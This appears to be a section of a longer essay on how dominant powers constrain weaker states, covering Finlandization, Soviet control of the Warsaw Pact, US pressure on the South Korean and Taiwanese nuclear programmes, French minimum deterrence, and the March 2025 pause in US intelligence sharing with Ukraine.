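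West German conservatives popularised the term "Finlandization" for this kind of deference in the late 1960s, when they accused their own government of moving towards it. Individual Finnish politicians had reason to defer. The crisis of 1958 had shown them that angering Moscow could have serious consequences, but they did not know exactly what would anger it. A minister who conceded too little might bring down the government, so it was safer to concede too much. Kekkonen strengthened this incentive by presenting himself as the one Finn whom Moscow trusted. Politicians then began to accuse their rivals of endangering relations with the Soviet Union, and many sought Soviet favour for themselves. Holmila and Ahonen argue that by the 1970s Finns were doing more than the Soviets to limit Finland's sovereignty.

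Ekedahl noticed that Finnish deference persisted even as a Soviet invasion became less likely. Finns had stopped asking what Moscow would do in a given case. In Pettit's terms, they were responding to Moscow's power, whether or not Moscow meant to use it.

Moscow often backed down when Finns did resist. In December 1970 Kekkonen complained that the Soviet ambassador was directing a campaign by Finnish Communists against the government, and Moscow recalled the ambassador. The Finnish armed forces turned down Soviet proposals for joint exercises in 1974 and 1978. In 1981 *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, praised one contender for the Centre Party's presidential nomination just as the party's convention opened. Time's *Pressures and profits of a special relationship with the Soviets* called this an obvious attempt to swing votes. The convention chose his opponent. Mauno Koivisto,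 a Social Democrat whose intentions the Soviet prime minister had openly doubted in 1969, then won the presidency.

### Trade with Western Europe

Finland found trade harder to give up than newspaper criticism, and bargained over it for more than a decade. Paper and wood pulp made up over half of its exports. In 1959 Britain, their largest buyer, joined Sweden, Norway, Austria and others in founding the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Finnish paper would face British duties that Swedish paper would not.

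Moscow opposed any Finnish link to a Western trade group. A treaty also entitled it to the lowest tariffs Finland gave any country, and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) could not let an outsider share its members' privileges. In 1960 Finland's president, Urho Kekkonen, persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to allow talks and promised in return to cut duties on Soviet goods as fast as those on EFTA goods. The EFTA countries disliked this but did not want to push Finland closer to Moscow. In 1961 they created a separate free-trade area with Finland, which gave it the benefits of membership without formally making it a member.

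The same approach failed in 1970. Finland had negotiated a customs union with Sweden, Norway and Denmark, and Moscow had at first seemed open to it. By late 1969 Soviet leaders feared that the union would draw Finland into the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. In February 1970 they told Kekkonen that Finland could not join. A month later the Finnish government announced that it would not sign.

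A trade agreement with the EEC itself mattered much more, because Britain was about to join. Finland's economic council calculated that exports of forest products would grow nine times as fast with free access to the enlarged EEC as without it. To reassure Moscow, Finland extended the 1948 treaty early, made concessions in bilateral trade and offered to recognise both East and West Germany. Parliament also gave Kekkonen four more years in office without an election. In 1973 Finland signed a free-trade agreement with the EEC and a cooperation agreement with Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation.

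Holmila and Ahonen think that little would have happened if Finland had signed only the first. They may be right, but Finnish ministers could not have known that, and the ministers remembered losing their oil in 1958. In the long run Finland gained from the exchange. The Soviet share of Finnish exports fell from about 18 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in the early 1970s, which weakened one of Moscow's main means of pressure.

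### East Germany and informal empire

In the Warsaw Pact states, Moscow supervised much more than which parties joined the cabinet. Soviet party, security and military officials worked alongside their local counterparts and, as Ekedahl describes, controlled important appointments and policies in defence, policing, foreign affairs and propaganda. They often did not need to coerce local rulers, because those rulers' own power depended on Soviet support.

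*Hierarchy under anarchy* (Wendt and Friedheim, 2011) uses East Germany to explain this kind of control, which it calls informal empire. Wendt and Friedheim treat sovereignty as rights that a state holds because others recognise them, so, like Krasner, they think a sovereign state can be subordinate to another. The dominant power influences who governs the weaker state and what those people take their interests to be. Leaders who owe their positions to a patron need less support from their own citizens, and they come to regard the patron's security as their own. Lake's account of hierarchy also includes acceptance of authority, but in East Germany those who accepted Soviet authority were largely people the Soviet Union had put in power.

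East Germany's leaders depended on Soviet support. Walter Ulbricht, the country's first leader, returned from exile in Moscow in 1945. Soviet tanks saved his government from a workers' uprising in 1953, and in 1961 he built the Berlin Wall because so many people were leaving for the West. Erich Honecker replaced him in 1971 with Soviet backing. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers remained in the country.

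It is hard to tell from outside whether Warsaw Pact leaders shared Moscow's aims or feared its power, since either would make them obey. Their behaviour when Moscow changed its policy gives some evidence. In the late 1980s the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev encouraged reform and open debate. The East German leader Erich Honecker refused to follow, and in November 1988 his government stopped distributing *Sputnik*, a Soviet magazine that it considered too critical of Communist history. Honecker had been loyal to the system that kept him in office, and although Moscow had helped create his interest in preserving that system, it could not easily change it.

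### Which reforms led to invasion

In October 1956 mass protests in Hungary turned into an armed uprising, and Imre Nagy, a reform-minded Communist, became prime minister. On 30 October he announced the end of one-party rule. The Soviet leadership decided that day not to crush the revolution by force, but changed its mind the next day. Nagy declared Hungary neutral and withdrew it from the Warsaw Pact on 1 November, after learning that more Soviet troops were crossing the border. The main assault began on 4 November. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting, and the new government hanged Nagy in 1958.

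Moscow decided to invade Hungary a day before Hungary withdrew from the Warsaw Pact, although people often cite the withdrawal as the cause. By the time of the decision, the Hungarian Communist Party had lost control of the country. Khrushchev also feared looking weak while Britain and France were attacking Egypt.

Poland went through a milder upheaval that same month and avoided invasion. Its new leader, Władysław Gomułka, let peasants leave collective farms, released the head of the Polish Catholic Church from detention and sent home the Soviet marshal who had been Poland's defence minister. He also kept the Communist Party in power and Poland in the Pact, and Khrushchev accepted the changes.

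Loyalty to the Warsaw Pact did not protect Czechoslovakia from invasion in 1968. Alexander Dubček, who became party leader that January, repeatedly promised to stay in the alliance and did not propose competitive elections. But his government abolished censorship, allowed independent political clubs and prepared to let party members elect their leaders by secret ballot. Soviet leaders saw that the party was losing control over information and appointments, including appointments in the army and the police. Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded on the night of 20 August.

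Under Soviet pressure, the Czechoslovak leadership restored censorship and removed reformers from their posts. The one major reform that survived, the division of the country into Czech and Slovak republics within a federation, did not threaten the party's monopoly on power. Moscow then announced that socialist countries had a duty to intervene wherever socialism was in danger, a policy Western governments called the Brezhnev Doctrine after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

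Moscow accepted economic reform by itself. János Kádár, whom the Soviets had installed in Hungary in 1956, freed companies from compulsory plan targets in 1968, the year of the invasion. In 1970 the head of a Soviet research institute said that Hungary had carried out more economic reforms than the Czechs had attempted. He attributed this to Kádár's frequent trips to Moscow to profess his friendship, and said that Kekkonen had won latitude in the same way.

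Moscow could accept political ideas in one country that it would not tolerate in another. In the mid-1960s it encouraged Finland's Communists to drop some of their Leninist dogmas so that they could join a coalition. According to Ekedahl, Soviet leaders then watched the Czechoslovak party adopt some of the same ideas while it was in power. Such ideas might help the Finnish party gain influence, but the Czechoslovak party might lose control of the state by adopting them.

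### Romania's separate foreign policy

Romania did nearly the opposite of what Czechoslovakia did. Soviet troops left Romania in 1958, and in the early 1960s Romanian leaders rejected a plan for Comecon that would have kept the country largely agricultural. In 1967 Romania established relations with West Germany, which no other Pact member except the Soviet Union had done, and kept its embassy in Israel after the other members broke off relations. It stayed out of the meetings that prepared the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. On 21 August its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, denounced the invasion before a huge crowd in Bucharest. Romania joined the International Monetary Fund in 1972.

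Moscow disliked all this but never invaded. Ceaușescu kept Romania in the Pact and was clearly no liberal. He controlled the press, maintained a large secret police force and, from 1966, banned most abortions to raise the birth rate. His foreign policy made him popular at home for a time because it appealed to national feeling.

Romania's autonomy therefore belonged mainly to its ruler, as it had in the princely states. Ordinary Romanians could say and do less than Hungarians, whose government supported Moscow on nearly every question of foreign policy. A state's freedom from outside control and its citizens' freedom can move in opposite directions.

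### Why the outcomes differed

Geography explains part of the pattern. East Germany and Czechoslovakia bordered West Germany, where NATO, the American-led alliance, had its largest forces. Romania bordered no NATO country, so Soviet planners could tolerate some disobedience there. Finland lay close to Leningrad, but occupying it might have driven neutral Sweden towards NATO and led Norway and Denmark to accept the foreign bases they refused in peacetime.

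Holmila and Ahonen put more weight on Finland's war record. Stalin had twice failed to conquer the country and knew another attempt might bring heavy losses. This probably helped Paasikivi in 1948. But because Finland had resisted, no Soviet army was stationed across the country in 1945 to put local Communists in charge of the police, as one did in Hungary and Romania. Comparing Finland with those countries therefore cannot separate the effect of the memory of the fighting from the effect of not being occupied.

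Domestic cohesion also mattered. Finnish Communists won about a fifth of the vote, but the other parties agreed to keep them out of the most sensitive posts. Czechoslovakia's Communists had won 38 per cent in 1946 and already controlled the police when they seized power in 1948. In countries where the Communist Party governed, autonomy depended most on the party's loyalty to Moscow and its grip on power. Kádár and Ceaușescu each satisfied Moscow on one or the other, but Dubček's promises about foreign policy could not make up for his party's weakening control.

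### What control cost, and how it ended

Occupying countries and supporting their governments was expensive. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had more than half a million soldiers in Eastern Europe. It also appeared to subsidise its allies by selling them oil and raw materials below world prices and paying more for their machinery and consumer goods than anyone else would have.

The economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous estimated these hidden subsidies by comparing prices in the bloc's trade with world prices. They put the total at $5.3 billion to $6.3 billion a year between 1974 and 1978. *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies* puts the subsidies at $10.4 billion in 1979 and $21.7 billion in 1980, after the world price of oil jumped. East Germany received $7.2 billion of the 1980 total and Romania only $0.2 billion, which would make sense if Moscow was paying for loyalty.

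Other economists disputed that interpretation. Members of any customs union trade with one another at prices that differ from world prices, so some of the supposed subsidy might have been an unplanned result of closing the bloc to outside competition. The totals also depended on guesses about what poorly made East European machinery would have sold for elsewhere. A CIA assessment from the Gorbachev years describes Moscow as both squeezing and subsidizing its allies in the 1970s. Moscow changed the bloc's pricing rules to profit from rising oil prices, and its allies had to export more and more to pay for their oil. But it still charged them less than the world price, accepted shoddy goods and let them run large trade deficits.

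The allies' economies had become a burden on the Soviet Union. Valerie Bunce's *Empire Strikes Back* traces the problem to the late 1960s, when East European leaders and Moscow tried to relieve economic pressure by reopening trade with the West. The East European countries came to depend on Western markets and loans, which also made them more dependent on the Soviet Union.

The Polish crisis of 1980–81 showed how reluctant Moscow had become to invade another ally. Solidarity, an independent trade union founded in 1980, soon had about ten million members, which by the standards of 1968 was ample reason to intervene. Soviet leaders massed troops near the border and pressed the Polish government to act. But on 10 December 1981, according to the minutes of a meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, KGB head Yuri Andropov said that they should not send troops even if Solidarity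 took control of Poland. He worried about Western sanctions, and the Soviet army was already fighting in Afghanistan. Three days later the Polish leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, imposed martial law with his own forces. Because he succeeded, Moscow's willingness to accept a Solidarity government was never tested.

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system, and announced that 50,000 soldiers would leave Eastern Europe. Solidarity won Poland's partly free elections in June 1989 and led the government by September. When crowds filled the streets of Leipzig in October, Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks. By the end of the year the Communist parties had lost their hold on power in all six of the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies. In Romania, where Ceaușescu had relied on his own police instead of the Soviet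 army, the change was violent and ended in his execution.

Hannes Adomeit's *Imperial Overstretch* (2016) describes Soviet leaders' growing awareness of the "costs of empire". Those costs help explain why Gorbachev wanted a different policy, though AI might lower some of them for a future hegemon. Gorbachev still had the troops to suppress the protests in 1989, so the costs did not force him to give up control. Another Soviet leader might have held on for years, at great expense. Once Gorbachev had ruled out force, governments that had relied on it for forty years fell within months.

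Finland's deference faded more slowly. As the Soviet Union began to break up, Finnish officials still played down the Baltic republics' demands for independence. Finland ended the 1948 treaty in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. It joined the European Union in 1995 and NATO in 2023.

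## Nuclear dominance: South Korea, Taiwan and France

The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons while it dominated Eastern Europe, but it controlled its allies with soldiers, oil and party officials. The United States also relied on non-nuclear means in the 1970s, when it set out to stop South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons, and both gave way. France had built its own bomb against American wishes a decade earlier and then told American troops to leave.

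### South Korea's French plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers in South Korea. Park Chung-hee, the country's authoritarian president, feared that the United States might abandon him, and he soon started a secret weapons programme. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) uses declassified American files to trace what followed.

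Park needed plutonium, which engineers extract from used reactor fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing. Under a 1956 agreement, South Korea could not reprocess American fuel without American consent. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) describes how Seoul approached American and Japanese companies in 1972, met opposition from Washington, and turned to France. In April 1975 it signed a contract with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a small reprocessing plant. The South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to matter. An American official answered that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

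South Korea was also buying a Canadian reactor. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, so Canada made the sale conditional on South Korea ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). South Korea ratified the treaty in the spring of 1975, but Park did not stop the weapons work. In June he told an American newspaper that his country would have to develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection.

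American officials looked for leverage in South Korea's civilian reactors. In July, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, by Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff, set out a plan to warn Seoul that it might lose an American loan for its second power reactor, Kori-2. The paper also linked the dispute to fuel licences for the first reactor, Kori-1.

Seoul refused for months. The acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, insisted that the plant was for research and offered to let Americans inspect it. He asked why Washington had not objected when Japan acquired the same technology. On 23 October he told the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, that South Korea would not cancel.

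In November two senior State Department officials, Habib and Lord (1975), proposed in *Korean Reprocessing* that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger take a tougher approach. They recommended threatening to withdraw a request to Congress for $249 million in financing for Kori-2 (a $132 million loan and $117 million in credits and guarantees, according to papers published by the National Security Archive at George Washington University). They also wanted to warn Seoul that future nuclear cooperation was at risk. They ruled out cutting off fuel that the United States had already contracted to supply and threatening the security relationship. They thought Park was partly bluffing, and that he expected Washington to back down.

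Their colleagues in the State Department's science bureau questioned how hard the United States could legitimately press an NPT member to give up a plant that the treaty allowed. These officials thought Park might want only the option of building a bomb later.

Sneider delivered the warning on 9 December. By then Washington had begun to close off South Korea's alternatives. Canada had postponed signing its reactor agreement. A French official had already told the Americans that reprocessing sales earned little, and that France would accept cancellation if the company recovered its costs. According to Choi and Lee, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing delayed approving the project because he wanted American help with missiles and computers. He preferred that Seoul cancel, because Gaullist politicians would have attacked him for giving in to Washington.

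Kissinger also gave Park a way to retreat. In a 1975 telegram to Sneider, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, he offered to explore building fuel factories in South Korea once Park had agreed to cancel. South Korea abandoned the French contract in late January 1976, the same week Canada signed its reactor agreement. Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister agreed that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

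### Did Washington threaten to withdraw its protection?

Historians disagree about whether the United States threatened to break its alliance with South Korea over Seoul's nuclear weapons programme. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes such a threat, especially after 1975. Han (2023), in *The Failed Plan*, finds no evidence that Washington traded security for an end to the programme, and attributes its end to pressure on suppliers and the offer of help with nuclear energy.

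Habib and Lord's memorandum supports Han on the French plant. But Habib and Lord also wanted Sneider to keep telling Seoul that cancelling the plant was of key importance to the whole relationship. In August the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, had told Park that a Korean bomb was the only thing that could undermine their countries' political ties. Park depended on some 40,000 American soldiers and could infer that a bomb would put their presence at risk.

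The threat probably became more explicit later. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reported that in May 1976, months after the cancellation, Schlesinger's successor Donald Rumsfeld warned that Washington would review its entire relationship with South Korea if the weapons work continued. Park suspended the programme that December under heavy American pressure, according to a CIA report discussed in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*. He got no lasting reassurance in return. President Ford had promised to keep American troops in South Korea, but his successor, Jimmy Carter, announced plans in 1977 to withdraw the ground forces and did not shelve them until 1979.

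IAEA inspectors monitored South Korea's reactors, and Canada had a veto over reprocessing fuel from the reactor it had sold. Despite this supervision, some weapons-related activity continued after 1976. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA.

Park kept control of almost everything else. He ruled by emergency decree, jailed opponents and steered credit to steel, shipbuilding and chemicals. American officials complained about the repression but did not stop it. South Korea also built a large nuclear power industry, with Kori-2 and the Canadian reactor among its early plants. The American veto covered a very small part of national policy, but within it Washington could target a single plant or contract. A 2015 agreement relaxed some restrictions, but South Korea still needs American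 consent to enrich uranium.

### Taiwan: three confrontations and a defector

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. American intelligence knew of it by 1966, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*. In 1973 Taiwan started up a Canadian research reactor of the type India used to produce its plutonium. Taiwan was even less able than South Korea to resist American pressure, because it had lost its United Nations seat to Beijing in 1971, bought most of its weapons from the United States, and planned power stations that would run on American-supplied fuel.

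The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes how the United States confronted Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978. In 1976, American diplomats complained that Taiwan was trying to acquire reprocessing technology. Taiwan's cabinet then publicly declared that it had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons, according to the Taipei Times (2007).

Washington did not rely on this promise. In 1977 the Carter administration sent experts to inspect Taiwan's laboratories, demanded an end to reprocessing work and made Taiwan shut down the research reactor for a time. If Taiwan had refused, it would have risked losing American nuclear cooperation, including fuel for its power stations. The following year American officials raised new suspicions about enriching uranium with lasers. Burr (2007) calls the campaign successful and mostly secret, but even with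 an ally that depended on the United States, American officials had been unsure whether the work had really stopped.

Taiwan had not permanently stopped its nuclear weapons work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. American officials quickly got the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to close the research reactor and give up the remaining reprocessing work. Twelve years of inspections had not established what Taiwan was doing, and Washington needed a source inside the laboratory, much as British Residents had needed informants at court.

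As in South Korea, the American veto did not extend far beyond nuclear weapons. Taiwan's rulers ended martial law in 1987, moved towards free elections and built a semiconductor industry. They also refused to negotiate with Beijing, even after Washington recognised it as China's government in 1979. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later, yet it could still shut a Taiwanese reactor in 1988. Washington kept its leverage because Taiwan still needed American weapons and informal support.

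### France builds its own force

France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960. De Gaulle, its president from 1959 to 1969, doubted that any American president would risk New York to save Paris. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, publicly called small national arsenals dangerous, expensive and lacking in credibility. President Kennedy offered France American missiles on terms that would have tied the missiles to NATO, and de Gaulle refused.

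In the mid-1960s Washington also blocked the sale of powerful American computers that French weapons scientists wanted, which encouraged France to launch a national computer programme. But French independence had limits. The first French nuclear bombers relied on American-built tanker aircraft to refuel on the way to distant targets.

In March 1966 de Gaulle told President Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated military command, under which allied officers, usually led by an American, would direct French forces in wartime. He gave foreign troops a year to leave. The United States moved tens of thousands of people and large stocks of equipment out of the country, and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Belgium. Johnson chose not to retaliate. France stayed in the alliance. It rejoined the command structure in 2009 but kept its nuclear forces outside it.

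The bomb was only part of the reason France could defy the United States over the bases. Nobody expected an American attack, but the arsenal made losing American protection less frightening. Geography also made that loss unlikely. American and allied armies in West Germany stood between France and the Soviet bloc, and they would have protected France whether or not it cooperated. Park's South Korea was more exposed, with North Korean troops about 50 kilometres from its capital.

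France could also build most of what it needed for a bomb, while South Korea and Taiwan had to buy crucial equipment from suppliers that Washington could influence. American policy changed once France had an arsenal, and from the early 1970s the United States secretly helped to improve French missiles. By late 1975 France was also asking for an advanced American computer for its programme. Giscard wanted this help, so he had a reason to let the South Korean deal fail.

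### How a small arsenal deters a much stronger state

French strategists, notably General Pierre Gallois, argued that a weak state did not need to match a strong one. It needed only to make conquest cost more than it was worth. In simple terms, an attack does not pay if

$$p \times L > V$$

where *V* is what the attacker would gain, *L* is the damage it would suffer from retaliation, and *p* is the chance that the retaliation happens and gets through. The Soviet Union might have survived the loss of its ten largest cities, but no Soviet leader could have thought France worth that price. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing them might have been too high. Strategists call this minimum deterrence, since the weaker side aims for enough destruction to deter and accepts a much smaller arsenal than its opponent's.

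The argument works only if the weaker state has a second-strike capability, meaning that some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Bombers and land-based missiles sit at known locations, but submarines can hide. A country needs several submarines to keep one hidden at all times, because others will be under repair, in training or travelling to and from patrol areas. France has four missile submarines and has kept at least one at sea since 1972. Britain also has four, though their missiles come from a stock it shares with the United States.

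If an attacker destroyed every French submarine in port but missed the one at sea, that submarine could still carry 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, or up to 96 warheads in total. A missile defence that stopped 90 per cent of 96 warheads would let nine or ten through. To be 99 per cent sure of stopping all 96, the defender would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one, assuming the interceptions are independent.

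The attacker would do better to find the submarine first. If it had a 50 per cent chance of finding each submarine at sea, and the searches were independent, it would find both of two submarines only a quarter of the time. Real searches would not be independent, because a new way to detect one submarine would probably expose the other as well. Whether AI could provide such a method matters greatly to the few middle powers that have these forces.

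Even if the submarine survives, a president who fired its missiles could expect the stronger state to destroy what was left of France. The threat behind minimum deterrence is believable if an enemy is about to destroy or conquer the country, but much less so if the enemy has seized a ship or imposed a tariff. Small arsenals therefore protect a state's survival better than they protect its everyday decisions. The stronger state faces a similar problem when it tries to use its own arsenal to make demands.

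### Why nuclear threats rarely dictate policy

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished in 1960 between deterrence, which discourages someone from acting, and compellence, which forces them to act or to stop something they have begun. A hegemon that wants to run other states' affairs needs to compel them.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) tested whether nuclear weapons help a state coerce other states. It used a dataset, described in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, of 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. States with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time and states without them 32 per cent, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book. Nuclear states did no better against targets without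 nuclear weapons, succeeding in only 16 per cent of those cases. One failure was the American demand in 1964 that North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing what a state wants, and that using them to punish a refusal would do the attacker more harm than good. They note in *Standoffs* that states making coercive demands have rarely threatened nuclear use openly. Their figures suggest that nuclear weapons bring no clear advantage in coercion, but do not prove that they make it harder. Nuclear states succeeded in only ten of about fifty attempts, so the gap between their 20 per cent success rate and the 32 per cent rate for non-nuclear states could be due to chance.

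The main criticism is selection bias. If a weak state gives in as soon as a nuclear power hints at a demand, no explicit threat follows and the case never enters the dataset. The remaining cases involve unusually stubborn targets. Sechser and Fuhrmann made statistical corrections for this, but *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) argues that the whole debate handles the problem badly. Downes and Glaser expect nuclear strength to matter most when a threat surprises its target, because the target had no chance to avoid the confrontation. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent.

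Other critics question how researchers classify crises. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* includes a complaint that the choice of "challenger" can be arbitrary, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig attacked the study on the blog Duck of Minerva. He reported a different result using another set of crises, where the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win.

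South Korea's reversal falls outside this kind of data because Washington threatened to withhold money and cooperation, not to attack. The data could therefore miss many cases in which states quietly obeyed. But American officials had to bargain over a $249 million reactor package, recruit Canada and reassure France, none of which would have been necessary if nuclear superiority alone could produce obedience. Their leverage came from the protection, finance and technology that Seoul wanted.

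Other allies without nuclear weapons openly defied nuclear powers. Iceland, which has no army, extended its fishing zone several times between 1958 and 1975, and each time Britain sent warships and eventually gave way. When New Zealand barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships in the mid-1980s, the United States suspended its defence commitment, but New Zealand kept the ban. American nuclear superiority did not give Washington a say over taxes, schools or courts in either country. It helped deter attacks on allies, and an ally that depended on that protection risked losing it by refusing too many American demands.

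### The debates of 2026

South Koreans are again discussing whether to have nuclear weapons, this time facing an openly nuclear-armed North Korea. In a Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 adults in late August 2026, 65 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent were opposed. *65% Say Our Country Should Also Go Nuclear* (Kim, 2026) reports majorities among supporters of both main parties, with 78 per cent of conservative supporters and 60 per cent of supporters of President Lee Jae Myung's Democratic Party in favour. A separate survey in September also found a majority in favour, according to n-tv's *Weniger Südkoreaner sind für Vereinigung mit Nordkorea* (2026).

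The August poll followed a major military exercise with the United States that President Trump had ordered cut back sharply (Chan 2026, *South Korean Poll*). An American general would still lead South Korean forces in a war. Forty-six per cent of poll respondents wanted Lee to take back that authority during his term, while 41 per cent preferred to wait.

Most South Koreans support having nuclear weapons, but officials have repeatedly said they do not plan to build them because of the threat of sanctions, according to *Over 60% of South Koreans Support Having Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. South Korea gets roughly a third of its electricity from reactors that run on imported uranium, so suppliers have even more leverage than they had in 1975. In simple polls, pollsters rarely ask people to weigh the consequences of sanctions.

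Seoul is instead pursuing conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, after Lee and Trump reached an agreement in October 2025. Sputnik reports a plan for at least three, with the first due to enter service in the late 2030s. Americans seem to accept the distinction between nuclear propulsion and nuclear weapons. *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a survey in which 58 per cent supported the submarines and 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb. Another survey, reported in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026), suggests that support for nuclear weapons in Japan or South Korea could rise rapidly if the other country acquired them.

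European governments doubt American commitments but do not want to break the NPT, so they have mostly discussed sharing the protection of existing arsenals. In July 2025 Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while each kept control of its own. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would add warheads and might temporarily station nuclear-capable aircraft in partner countries. Germany and Poland are among those interested. These countries would depend less on Washington, but only the French president could order the weapons' use. They would have to trust Paris with the decision that de Gaulle refused to leave to the United States.

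## Military dominance: the 2025 cut in American intelligence to Ukraine

Governments that rely on American nuclear protection usually also rely on American satellites, intelligence and weapons parts. Washington can withhold these without ending an alliance or moving troops. In March 2025 it withheld several of them from Ukraine, which was not an ally but had been fighting a Russian invasion with American help for three years.

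### Eight days in March

On 28 February 2025 President Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argued in front of television cameras in the Oval Office. Trump wanted a quick ceasefire, while Zelensky wanted security guarantees first. On 3 March Trump stopped deliveries of American weapons, including some that had already reached Poland.

CIA director John Ratcliffe said on 5 March that the United States had suspended intelligence support as well. According to Ukrinform's *US intel chief confirms end of pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine*, he also said that Washington intended to work with Kyiv to lift the restrictions. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates the pause to 3 March and describes it as pressure on Zelensky to accept a 30-day ceasefire.

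Seyler (2025) reported for ABC News that Ukrainian forces then lost access, on 6 March, to satellite images from Maxar, a leading American supplier. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and imagery for the American government, confirmed that it had suspended Ukraine's use of a portal where approved foreign users can see images that Washington has bought from private companies.

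American and Ukrainian delegations met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 11 March, in what Michigan Public (2025) described as their first high-level meeting since the freeze. Ukraine accepted the ceasefire proposal, and the United States agreed to resume arms deliveries and intelligence sharing. Users began to regain access to the imagery portal the next day (Euromaidan Press, *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*, 2025). Poland's defence ministry then confirmed that American weapons were again passing through the logistics hub at Jasionka (Euromaidan Press, *Intelligence sharing, security assistance from US has been restored*).

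### What Ukraine lost and what others could supply

Ukraine used Maxar's satellite images to track Russian troop movements and assess damage in occupied territory and Russia. Militarnyi's *Maxar Cuts Off Ukraine’s Access To Satellite Imagery* adds that American intelligence helped Ukraine strike strategic targets in Russia and aim American precision weapons near the front. Ukrainian crews could still fire their American rockets during the pause, but guided rockets need accurate coordinates, and old coordinates are of little use against mobile command posts and missile launchers.

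Missile warning was harder to replace. American satellites detect the heat of a ballistic missile within moments of launch, before most ground radars can. A missile fired from 300 kilometres away can arrive in about five minutes, so losing even a minute or two of warning leaves civilians less time to reach shelter and air-defence crews less time to prepare. It is unclear whether these warnings stopped. RBC-Ukraine cited a CNN report that the United States was still giving Ukraine some intelligence during the pause.

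Ukraine's front-line units also kept Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, said during the pause that the whole Ukrainian front would collapse if he turned Starlink off, then said he would never do so. Washington therefore left a possibly stronger form of pressure unused.

European states could replace some of the imagery at once. France's defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said Paris was providing military intelligence to Kyiv, according to Carleton University's daily record (2025). The European company Airbus sells pictures about as detailed as Maxar's. Ukraine also had access to radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, because a Ukrainian charity had bought the use of one from the Finnish company Iceye in 2022. But these suppliers had fewer satellites between them, so they photographed each place less often.

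Europe had no working network of missile-warning satellites to offer Ukraine. It also could not quickly replace the interceptors for the American-made Patriot batteries that were Ukraine's main defence against ballistic missiles. France and Italy make a system that can stop some ballistic missiles, but Ukraine had very few units.

### Effects on the battlefield

On the night of 6 March, Russia attacked Ukrainian energy facilities with dozens of missiles and nearly 200 drones. Associated Press' *Russia attacks Ukraine's energy supplies as US cuts its access* described Ukraine's ability to defend itself and strike inside Russia as significantly diminished. Russia had carried out attacks of that size before the US paused intelligence sharing, so the raid alone is weak evidence of the pause's effect. French-supplied Mirage fighters helped repel the attack, on their first reported combat mission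 for Ukraine.

Ukraine also kept attacking targets deep inside Russia. Hours before the Jeddah talks, it launched what was then its largest drone attack of the war, and Russia claimed to have shot down 337 drones, 91 of them over the Moscow region. Ukraine built those drones itself, and it could locate fixed targets such as oil refineries with older intelligence. The cutoff probably did more harm to attacks on moving targets.

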